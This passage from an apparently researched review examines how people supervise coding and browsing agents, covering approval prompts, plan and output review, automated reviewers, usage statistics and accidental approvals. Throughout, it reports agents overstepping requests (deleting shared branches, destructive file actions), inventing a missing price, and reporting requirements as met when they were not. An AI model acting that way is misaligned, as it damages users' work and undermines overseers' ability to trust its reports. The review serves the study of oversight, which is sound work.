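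Real people probably don't adjust that far. When Wolfe and colleagues made targets rare in visual searches, people missed more of them, but detection fell much less. Anthropic's testers also approved most of the dangerous commands that came early in the session, before they had much chance to learn how rare such commands were, though they may have expected danger to be rare from the start.

Session length explains less of the difference in catch rates, because the testers' early rate of 17 percent was already far below the 60 percent in Yan's study. The type of harm should, if anything, have raised the testers' rate, since a clearly dangerous command seems easier to refuse than $12 travel insurance. This assumes that the testers cared what happened to a test environment.

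Wording is a more plausible cause. Yan's participants read sentences such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. But the players of the approval game also read raw commands, and they stopped nearly nine in ten of the obviously destructive ones. Technical wording can't have much hindered people who knew the commands and were watching for harmful ones, but it may have hindered any of Anthropic's testers who weren't programmers.

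The participants also had different tasks. Yan told people that their role was "like supervising a new assistant", Hossain and colleagues asked theirs to approve or deny proposals, and the game was entirely about approvals. Only Anthropic's testers had other work, which each prompt interrupted. Most people encounter approval prompts this way in practice, so Anthropic's setup is the most realistic of the four for everyday coding, even though its stakes were the least real. Someone who opens a banking app to approve a single payment is closer to Yan's participants.

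None of these experiments separates the effect of bad commands being rare from the effect of having other work to do. To do that, a researcher would have to show similar people the same commands on the same screen, and vary only how many of the commands are bad or whether approving them is the main task. Hossain and colleagues call for studies that vary the share of harmful requests.

Another open question is whether making people predict an action's effect before they approve it would help. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the hacker convention DEF CON, describes a classroom pilot with high school students that compares such predictions with plain confirmation. The pilot counts how often students catch planted misbehaviour and, unlike Anthropic's comparison, how often they flag clean requests. The published abstract gives no results.

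## Experiments on reviewing and editing agents' plans and work

People sometimes review an agent's plan or finished work instead of judging each action separately. A programmer may let an agent write a whole function and then check the code, and someone planning a trip may read the agent's list of intended steps before it carries out any of them. Both have more information than a single approval prompt would give them, and usually more time, but they also have to work out which parts to check.

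### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In each task the agent wrote one function straight into the file. Two functions were correct. Two had a defect that made automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect: they passed the checks but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

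Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Silent defects that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The person did some checking of their own | 65 |
| They checked something that the task's requirements made risky | 40 |
| They produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| They recognised what the result meant | 30 |
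| They fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without passing through every stage. The biggest drop comes after the first row. People reran the example they were given or asked the agent to "check" its code without telling it what to look for.

In one task, the function had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge was relevant to the requirements but couldn't have exposed this defect. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should be zero, but a person has to suspect refunds first to think of that test. Similarly, a user who asks an agent whether deleting the old branches is safe has done some checking, but still doesn't know who uses those branches.

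Very few of these failures can have been slips of the hand. In five cases, the person had a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Knowledge helped. The six beginners fixed 17 percent of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 percent and the seven advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so practice at delegating work doesn't seem to teach people how to check it. Participants spent longer on the tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

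The overall fix rate of 39 percent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 8 percent of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75 percent in the billing task. They also fixed more in the last three tasks (18 of 35) than in the first three (10 of 36, or 28 percent), after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They were no more likely to check in the second half, but their checks more often exposed the defect. One participant said the earlier results "made me think there might be a trap". Programmers at work rarely get a warning like that, so the 28 percent rate may be closer to how they would do.

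### The task after a visible failure

A failed check might make people more alert on the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when a correct task came in between. If that difference is real, one correct task is enough to make people less alert again.

This result is based on very few people. Each participant did the three kinds of task in the same order in both halves of the study, so the 24 defects came from 12 people and the 11 defects from six. A few weak programmers among those six could have produced much of the difference. The tasks also varied in difficulty and were not the same in the two groups, although the difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each task's average. The p-value in their main test was 0.046, just under the usual threshold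 of 0.05.

The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. The overall rate for silent defects that followed a visible failure implies that participants fixed 14 of them, but the counts for the two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's fix rate doubles to 18 percent.

A fading burst of alertness wouldn't fully explain the pattern. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in the same half, participants fixed 39 percent of the defects. The 50 percent is only moderately higher, but the 9 percent is far lower. If people were only relaxing after a scare, they should have returned to about 39 percent. They may have become complacent, or the six people may have been unlucky or less skilled. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

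### Wrong answers that come with a reasonable explanation

A person can test what a coding agent produces, but when an agent researches a question on the web, the person often has only its answer and its trace, the record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such answers. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a browser agent's plan, actions and screenshots.

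In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, a participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The participant read in the agent's log that all three items were in the cart, but the cart on the website held only two.

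The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People correctly rejected 39 percent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent when they saw a short text linked to the evidence, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers used different tasks for each summary, which may explain some of the gap. But the participants' explanations also suggest a weakness in showing people the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the steps had seemed sensible, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". The steps can be reasonable in outline even if the agent carried one of them out badly.

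For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that put the requirements and assumptions beside the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
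| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time taken when the person caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when the person accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Counts derived from the published averages show that the small rise in accuracy came entirely from how people judged right answers, two of which they had rejected with the ordinary trace. People caught the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces. With the new one, they caught them about 15 percent faster and were more confident when they missed one.

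With only 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a moderate decline to a large improvement, and the interval for speed includes a slight slowdown. Many participants also used the open browser to do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the differences in results and which few people would do for an ordinary question.

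In the new interface, the researchers put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, so participants saw a tick even when the report was wrong. Like the description "Delete old branches" above a command, the agent's summary is likely to leave out any error the agent failed to notice.

### How sure people are when they miss an error

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who missed a silent defect were usually still confident in their solution, so they had little reason to ask for help. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect (79 percent). In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones. If code had gone to a second reviewer only when the first reviewer's confidence was 3 or lower, the second reviewer would have seen 9 of the 43 missed defects.

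In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when 37 people supervised an agent working across several office and messaging applications. At certain points, the researchers asked them three questions about what the agent had changed and what it was now trying to do. People using an ordinary chat interface were 71 percent confident on average, but only 9 of 20 sets of answers were entirely right. People using an interface that displayed the current state of each record were about equally confident, and 12 of 21 sets were entirely right.

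People's confidence is probably misleading because they base it on the evidence they have seen. A passed check or a row of ticks raises it, but a defect they miss doesn't lower it. One participant in the programming study said of the test cases and automatic checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

People judged their own thoroughness somewhat better. Sixteen programmers each fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of 5, on the task where they fixed the defect. But finding the defect may itself have made them feel more thorough, which could partly explain the higher rating. The ratings were also useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally rated themselves high didn't check more than people who rated themselves low.

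Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to rate kinds of agent failure. The kinds they considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of how often users catch each kind of failure, and people who know that such failures exist can still miss one when it happens.

### Reviewing the plan or reviewing each step

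A user can also intervene earlier. In plan review, the user reads and may change the agent's intended steps before it starts. In step review, the user decides on actions as they come up. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people try four ways of overseeing an agent on live websites. The four differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person was involved.

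The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people faced a problematic action than whether they corrected one they could see. When people worked from a plan, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people didn't become correspondingly better at intervening when it did take one.

The number of problematic actions left uncorrected is the number the agent takes multiplied by the share people fail to correct. As a made-up example, suppose an agent takes 20 problematic actions in 100 tasks and people correct half of them, leaving 10 uncorrected. If plan review cuts the 20 to 12 and people still correct half, 6 go uncorrected, which is 40 percent fewer even though people are no better at noticing problems.

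Reviewing a plan can remove a bad step before the agent attempts it, but not a problem that arises only when the agent is using the actual website. A plan to look up the aquarium's prices and compare them would have looked fine, because the agent went wrong only later, when it couldn't find a price and made one up. By then the person needed to realise that a decision was required. Chen and colleagues concluded from participants' accounts that stepping in depended on recognising such moments, as well as on having the controls to act.

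The weaker effect on correction has two other possible explanations. People who have approved a plan may watch its execution less closely because they feel they have already made the decision. Or plan review may remove the obvious problems and leave the subtle ones. An unchanged correction rate would then hide a real improvement, because people would be correcting harder problems at the same rate.

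Reviewing a plan and reviewing individual commands help catch different errors. A line in a plan such as "delete old branches" lets the user object to the whole idea, but the word `origin` appears only in the command. When users review forty separate commands, they can see every detail but may struggle to notice that the job as a whole has gone beyond the request. According to *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which evaluates a plan mode for spreadsheet agents, earlier research found that explicit planning can make tasks clearer and agents easier to steer, but can also add to the user's mental load.

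### Changing one field of a booking

When Magentic-UI paused to ask for approval, some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to offer an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting. Editing lets people do that, but they then write part of the action themselves, and often nobody else checks what they wrote.

Suppose an agent proposes a hotel stay from Tuesday 9 March to Friday 12 March, three nights at $180 each, or $540, and a taxi from the airport on the 9th. The user's flights have moved, so the whole trip now has to start and end a day later. The form has separate fields for arrival, departure, number of nights, total price and taxi date, and changing one doesn't update the others.

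1. **Deciding what to change.** The user may think "I now arrive on the 10th" and not consider that everything else moves too. This is a mistake rather than a slip.
2. **Choosing the field.** The arrival and departure dates look alike and sit side by side. A user who opens the wrong one has made a description-similarity slip.
3. **Entering the date.** The user may mistype a digit, at something like the rates measured for other number entry. They may also type 10/3 into a form that expects the month first, which is a mode error and produces a booking for 3 October.
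4. **Changing the other fields.** The user means to move the departure date next, but answers a message and forgets, which is a lapse. Or they usually correct one date and press Approve, and do the same this time, which is a capture slip.
5. **Checking the result.** The user looks at the field they changed, sees 10 March and approves. The old values make the form look right, because "3 nights" and "$540" are exactly what the user expects, although the dates now cover only two nights.

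The taxi then arrives a day early, and the user has no room for the last night. Some hotel software would detect that the dates don't match the number of nights, but other software would recalculate the price for two nights and accept the booking. A check for impossible values wouldn't help, because each date is possible on its own.

The agent may then notice the change and correct the taxi, or it may carry on with its original plan. It may also change things the user wanted to keep. In Yang and colleagues' automated tests, which involved no human participants, an agent that planned before acting sometimes altered neighbouring form fields when it revised its plan. In their example of a linked change, a project briefing moves by one day, so the calendar entry and the announcement to the team have to change, but a flight already booked has to stay the same. A form that shows a single tool call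 may not show any of these other records.

The user could instead reject the proposal and tell the agent to move the whole trip by a day. This avoids mistyped dates and leaves the agent to update every field. But the user must then review a new proposal, and may check only whether the arrival date has changed.

### How often people introduce errors when they edit

No published study appears to report how often people introduce errors when they edit an agent's plan or tool call. The closest studies measured other things.

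Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, collected CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 web tasks that 20 people completed together with an agent. It contains 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people. The researchers analysed when people stepped in and found that they did so to correct the agent's errors, enforce their own preferences, or help with pages the agent couldn't handle. The analysis doesn't cover how many of the human steps were wrong, but the dataset has plenty of them in which to look for slips.

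Adding that afterwards would be difficult because someone would need to know what the participant intended at each step, and participants often hadn't decided. Some asked the agent to buy toothpaste and thought about the brand only when they saw what it was choosing.

Other researchers have studied editing as a way to repair an agent's work. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) sorts 24 edits that users made to messages between agents, 14 of which made the instructions more specific. In *Plover*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets users revise the plan of an agent operating a computer screen. According to Yang and colleagues, one of Plover's own authors stepped in on 26 failed runs and improved 23. That is roughly the best an expert can do with runs already known to have failed, whereas an ordinary user might also break a working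 plan by editing it.

Letting people edit a plan, rather than only approve or reject it, can introduce new errors. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could add and rewrite steps in an agent's plan before it ran. The software turned each step into a single action, so combining two steps would have produced a faulty plan, even if it read well.

Yang and colleagues came closest to measuring whether edits succeed. Their participants had to change certain fields partway through a task while leaving other records alone, either by typing instructions in a chat or by editing the values directly. With each interface, 12 of 35 interventions matched the expected result when participants made them, and 18 of 35 matched it by the end of the task. Participants still felt more in control when they could edit the values directly (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for chat).

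A failure rate of about two thirds is far too high for typing errors to explain. Some people probably misunderstood what had to change, and others may have missed a field or changed one they should have left alone, but we can't tell these causes apart from the scores.

By the end of the task, 36 of the 37 participants had succeeded with exactly one of the two interfaces, and nobody had succeeded with both. If the two outcomes had been unrelated, about nine people would have succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how individuals intervened, but a person who is good at intervening should tend to succeed with both interfaces. Something in the design, such as which tasks people received with which interface, may have decided many of the outcomes. The one-third and one-half success rates are therefore weak evidence about editing in general.

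Researchers could measure editing errors directly without much difficulty by giving people written instructions for a change, such as moving a trip by a day, and comparing every field of the approved action with the correct result. Recording which fields each person opened would help distinguish a mistyped arrival date from a forgotten departure date. For now, error rates for typing numbers can be used to estimate how often people mistype the field they change, but there is no comparable figure for how often they forget to change other fields.

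## What usage records from deployed agents show

Companies that sell agents can record how their customers answer every approval prompt on real projects, where wrong answers have consequences, and at a scale no laboratory study has. But they usually can't tell whether the answer a user pressed was the right one.

In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. In August it reported 97 percent, so the rejection rate had more than halved, from 7 to 3 percent. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer things worth refusing. The people answering prompts had also changed, because some users had moved to the new auto mode. Anthropic gives no sample size or period for either figure, so outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

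### Why people reject more plans than commands

According to Anthropic's August article, users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented, thirteen times the rate for individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which is probably part of the explanation. Users usually see a plan while they are still thinking about what they want, but they see a command in the middle of the job, when it can look like a detail of something they have already agreed to.

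But people would reject plans more often than individual steps even if they read both equally carefully, because one bad step is enough to reject a plan. If each step has an independent 3 percent chance of drawing an objection, a user would object to something in 39 percent of sixteen-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). The number of steps is invented, but the example shows that the gap doesn't have to come from inattention.

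People also have more reasons to reject a plan than a single command. A user who only wanted to fix a typo on a login page may reject a safe plan to rewrite the page, as a way of asking for a better plan. A command to list the files in a folder gives the user much less to disagree with. Still, the 39 percent suggests that users don't simply approve whatever Claude Code proposes, unless the people who ask for plans are unusually careful.

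### Automated reviewers approve nearly everything too

Most of the approved commands may have been harmless, so the 97 percent isn't an error rate. Automated reviewers, which don't get tired, approve about as often as people do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer OpenAI built for Codex, its coding agent. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach, and has to ask before doing anything outside it. In an illustrative 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted a person in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

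Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks. Claude Code's users reject 3 percent, which is between the two software reviewers' rates. This means a careful reviewer could approve 97 percent of prompts, but it doesn't show that people review as well as the software, because the products and the actions differ. Which prompts people refuse matters more than how many, and Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 percent of the planted dangerous commands.

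OpenAI also ran its reviewer on requests that its staff had approved in March 2026. The reviewer agreed with 99.1 percent of those approvals. The remaining 0.9 percent may be the closest thing to a public count of doubtful approvals in real work. But Trębacz and colleagues don't report whether the staff or the reviewer was right in those cases, and the reviewer missed about 10 percent of overreach in a separate test with synthetic examples.

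A rate calculated over all prompts also gives the most weight to the people who answer the most prompts. Cursor reports that its most engaged 10 percent of users account for nearly two thirds of the text its models process. If prompts in Claude Code are distributed as unevenly across users, the 97 percent figure mostly reflects how heavy users respond.

Approval rates cover only products that request approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) studied destructive tools in software that connects agents to outside services and found that 16 of 25 applications had no approval step for these tools. When the application or other host program didn't request approval, the tool's own software did so in only 3.3 percent of the pairings studied.

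### How people stop the prompts from appearing

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let shell commands run without asking for approval. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that starts the Python interpreter. Under that rule, an agent can write and run a Python program to do almost anything, including delete shared branches. Anthropic considers such rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing everything.

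Those percentages appear to be shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one that removed most of the protection. The share of users with rules was also growing by about one percentage point a week. Wang and colleagues point out that these permissions accumulate and that products offer no systematic way to narrow them, so some growth would happen even if users' attitudes stayed the same.

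Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure includes anyone who once silenced prompts for a single harmless command. It is more worrying that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, because these users had turned off the prompts before knowing what the agent would propose.

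OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues write that a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of the agent with its restrictions off. These people work at a company that builds agents, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to be the main reason. Approval prompts are a burden for anyone who works with an agent all day, and Anthropic says Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it.

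Commands that match a standing rule run without a prompt, so they aren't counted in the approval rate. Narrow rules also remove the prompts people find most routine, which should leave a higher share of questionable ones, but people still approved 97 percent of the remaining prompts.

Some people lose approval prompts without meaning to. In *Run mode not respected*, a post on Cursor's user forum, Paul_Boudreaux complained about a box labelled "Enable Auto-review" that Cursor had added to its approval prompt. The box was already ticked, so pressing Run to approve one command also changed the setting for later ones. Cursor replied that the box was an intentional nudge but conceded that it wasn't clear enough on consent. The new mode still reviewed risky commands, but the case shows that a company can't assume users meant to change a setting just because it changed.

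### Fewer prompts through a sandbox

Companies have also tried to make most prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code and reported that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic built it after approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

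The sandbox lets the agent change files in its working folder but not elsewhere, and blocks network connections by default. The user gets a prompt when a command tries to cross one of these boundaries. Unlike a standing rule, the sandbox limits the damage from a harmful command that nobody reviews.

The agent can still ruin files in the working folder, however. The network boundary also works by server, and Anthropic says the user is asked to confirm each new internet domain the agent requests. A user who has approved the company's code server so that the agent can upload work may also have allowed `git push origin --delete`, because both commands contact the same server.

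Cursor's sandbox had a smaller effect. *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (The Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026) reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than others. Stops and permission prompts aren't quite the same measure, and Anthropic's employees may do different work from Cursor's customers, so the two figures don't show which sandbox is better. Neither company reports whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer harmless prompts did not refuse more of the overreach.

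### Interrupting instead of approving

People who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is everything the agent does between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

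The figures fit that account, but they don't establish that individuals change in this way. The data on automatic approval covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day, and may have worked differently from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

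Some actions also finish before a user can interrupt them. A user has time to stop an agent that is spending twenty minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes two branches may take only a second. In a separate sample of tool calls from agents that other developers had built, Anthropic classified only 0.8 percent as irreversible. That proportion is reassuringly low, but a busy agent makes many tool calls, so irreversible ones could still add up.

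*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent collection of almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back after about 46 percent of them, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A model classified the messages, and the programmers were early adopters who may be more attentive than most. Many of the objections must also have concerned ordinary faults in the code rather than dangerous actions. Even so, people who object this often to finished work are clearly not passive, so general indifference is less likely to explain the 97 percent.

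The same logs give another reason not to treat acceptance as a measure of quality. Users kept 65 percent of the lines the agent produced when it wrote virtually all the code that ended up in the project, compared with 56 percent when they shared the writing. But an automated scanner found that the code they saved introduced about three times as many security flaws per line when the agent wrote virtually all of it. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher acceptance could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The higher rate of flaws makes less scrutiny more plausible, though the two groups may also have been building different things.

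### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared manual and automatic review in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and the company's safety pipeline had flagged them for review. A model graded each session for harm, on Anthropic's 0-to-10 scale, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored 7 or more for severity. Deleting rows from a live database would score 7. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 percent. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

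Some of the harmful commands in those manual sessions may have run without anyone being asked to approve them. In manual mode, a command that matches a standing rule runs without a prompt, and about half of command-line users had such rules. Auto mode sets the broadest rules aside, which may explain some of the difference between the modes. That part of the difference would still count against manual mode as people actually set it up, but it wouldn't show how well they judge the prompts they see.

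Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode didn't become the default until August. Those who switched may have been more experienced or may have written clearer instructions. Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, so anyone who followed that advice kept their most dangerous work in manual mode. This could raise the manual figure for severe harm, but it doesn't explain as well why the gap also appeared at lower severities. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because agents in that mode work for longer stretches and so have more chances to do harm in each session.

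How sessions entered the comparison could matter even more, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose, hypothetically, that each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious harm. The pipeline flags all the harmful sessions along with many harmless ones, for a total of 381 in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode. The shares would then be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, exactly as published, although the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode or what triggers a flag.

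Grading by a model adds further doubt. The grader had to judge how explicitly a user had asked for something, which is difficult with a request like "clean up old branches". If it made the same errors in both modes, they would probably make the gap harder to see rather than create it. But the automated reviewer is also a model, and the grader may miss the same harmful actions that the reviewer wrongly passed, which would make auto mode seem safer than it was. Anthropic's article doesn't describe people checking the grades.

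Because of these problems, the comparison is weak evidence that automatic review prevents more harm. Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence because people and the automatic reviewer judged the same commands. A company could get similar evidence from real work by randomly assigning willing users to a mode and grading a random sample of all their sessions.

A smaller record, of 52 real cases that Anthropic collected for its spring article, suggests what attentive people can contribute. In each case, an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Employees refused some of these actions when they came up, and others came to light later. The automated reviewer would have allowed 17 percent of the 52, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews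 every action. The collection can't show how many people review that carefully, because it leaves out every harmful action that nobody noticed.

### What no published record measures

No company appears to have published a count of accidental approvals. Anthropic's autonomy study sorted 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause and listed five common reasons, which cover 68 percent of them. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing context or corrections. Taking back a mistaken approval isn't on the list, but it could be among the remaining third. Many actions also finish before anyone can interrupt them, so a mistaken approval may never show up as an interruption.

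Published records also don't include how long people spend on each prompt, though software could easily log it. Someone who approves a three-line command in a fifth of a second can't have read it. Long times would be harder to interpret, because the user may have been away or busy with another agent. Among Cursor's most engaged users, 86.6 percent had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2 percent of those between the median and the top tenth.

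The third missing figure is how often people later regret an approval. A company could adapt the method Adelman and colleagues used for wrong-patient orders by searching for approvals that users soon followed with an interruption or a command to reverse the action, then asking a sample of those users what had happened. This would miss any damage they discovered days later. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that researchers still know little about how practitioners assess individual permission requests. Their answers would also help fill that gap. For now, most evidence about regretted approvals comes from users who chose to describe them publicly.

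## What users report and how incidents happened

Users who complain publicly about approving the wrong thing usually explain what they were trying to do when they pressed the key, so their complaints can show how these mistakes happen, though not how often. In the clearest reports of accidental approval, the user is busy with something else, often typing the next message, and a keypress meant for that answers an approval prompt instead.

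### Keys meant for something else

One Cursor user lost files this way and described it on the company's forum in *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*. They were typing a message while the agent worked, and just as they were about to press Enter to send it, a pop-up appeared with a prompt to "checkout files". The Enter accepted it. The prompt probably referred to Git's `checkout` command, which can replace files with earlier saved versions and discard later changes. The user had to start recreating the lost work. They said Cursor had fixed this fault before, but it had come back in this version, built in August 2025.

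More care wouldn't have prevented this slip. People take roughly a fifth of a second to react to something new on a screen, which is too slow to stop a finger that is already on its way down.

*CMD+Enter confirms deletion instead of sending new message to the agent* describes another case, in which Cursor's agent proposes deleting a file and the user doesn't answer the confirmation prompt, which may then scroll out of view. When the user writes another message and presses Command and Enter together to send it, Cursor treats the keypress as consent and deletes the file. The company's staff confirmed the bug and wrote that it could "trigger a destructive action without clear consent". They advised users to answer any pending deletion before typing, but this requires users to remember a prompt that may no longer be on the screen.

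People who approve something by accident may not know what they approved. In *ENTER for search interface conflicts with ENTER for agent approval dialog*, a user describes searching through a chat and pressing Enter just as the agent asked for approval. The user wrote, "Hopefully this approve did not harm me".

The same conflict between shortcuts can also reject an action the user wanted. Eugen reports in *Queing the next messages cancels dialog to run the command* that sending a message cancelled a command they had meant to approve. Eugen_Konkov reports in *CMD+ENTER confirms / approves instead of sends new message* that a single keypress both approved a request and queued the message. The names and the staff's replies suggest that one person posted these two reports and the one about searching, so the number of complaints overstates the number of people affected.

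The problem persists partly because many users want Enter to approve commands. In late August 2025, a new version of Cursor began moving the keyboard focus to the code editor whenever a prompt appeared, and Enter stopped approving commands. Several users complained in the thread *Enter key short cut not working on macOS to run terminal command*, and one called pressing Return to confirm "natural muscle memory". Another wrote that they "ran a command unintentionally several times". The new version also caused people who were halfway through a message to type into their code by accident.

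Other coding agents have had similar problems. SynapseAI's *VS Code*, an entry in a database of agent errors, summarises a report that pressing Enter, Space, 1 or 2 could approve a Claude Code prompt that appeared while someone was typing. The entry suggests using a script that answers the prompts automatically. The script refuses commands containing `rm -rf` or `git push --force` and allows all others, so `git push origin --delete old-login old-search` from the running example would run without the user reviewing it.

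In Crush, a coding agent from the company Charm, users can answer a permission prompt with a single letter: "a" allows the action, "s" allows it for the session and "d" denies it. Someone who was typing "also" when a prompt appeared could therefore have approved the action with the first letter. In *fix(permissions): ignore all keys briefly after dialog opens (#3055)*, Klukas changed Crush to ignore keys for a moment after a prompt opens. Charm's *Friday patch* describes the change as a way to stop users accepting or denying something by mistake.

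Software can also override a choice the user has made correctly. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026) lists a fix for dialogs that selected the previously highlighted option when someone pressed an arrow key and then Enter in quick succession. If an approval prompt behaved this way with Yes highlighted, a user who quickly moved to No and pressed Enter would have approved the action, and would probably have thought the mistake was their own. The same update stopped the focus from jumping between open Claude tabs when a window reloaded. A jump like that could lead someone to answer a prompt in the wrong session, although none of these reports describes anyone doing so.

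None of these accounts describes a person who read a prompt, decided to reject it and then pressed approve by mistake, either. Such slips may be rare. People may also be less likely to post about them because they have no bug to report.

### 290 reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

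They judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. These add up to 111, so six reports must belong to both groups. Most reports had other causes as well. The model's errors contributed to 168, and failures in the software around the model contributed to 218.

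Zhong and colleagues give an example of an uninformative prompt. To replace one word in a file, Codex asked the user to approve a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The replacement was only a small part of the text on the screen. The highlighted answer was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", which would also approve later uses of a command that can rewrite other files.

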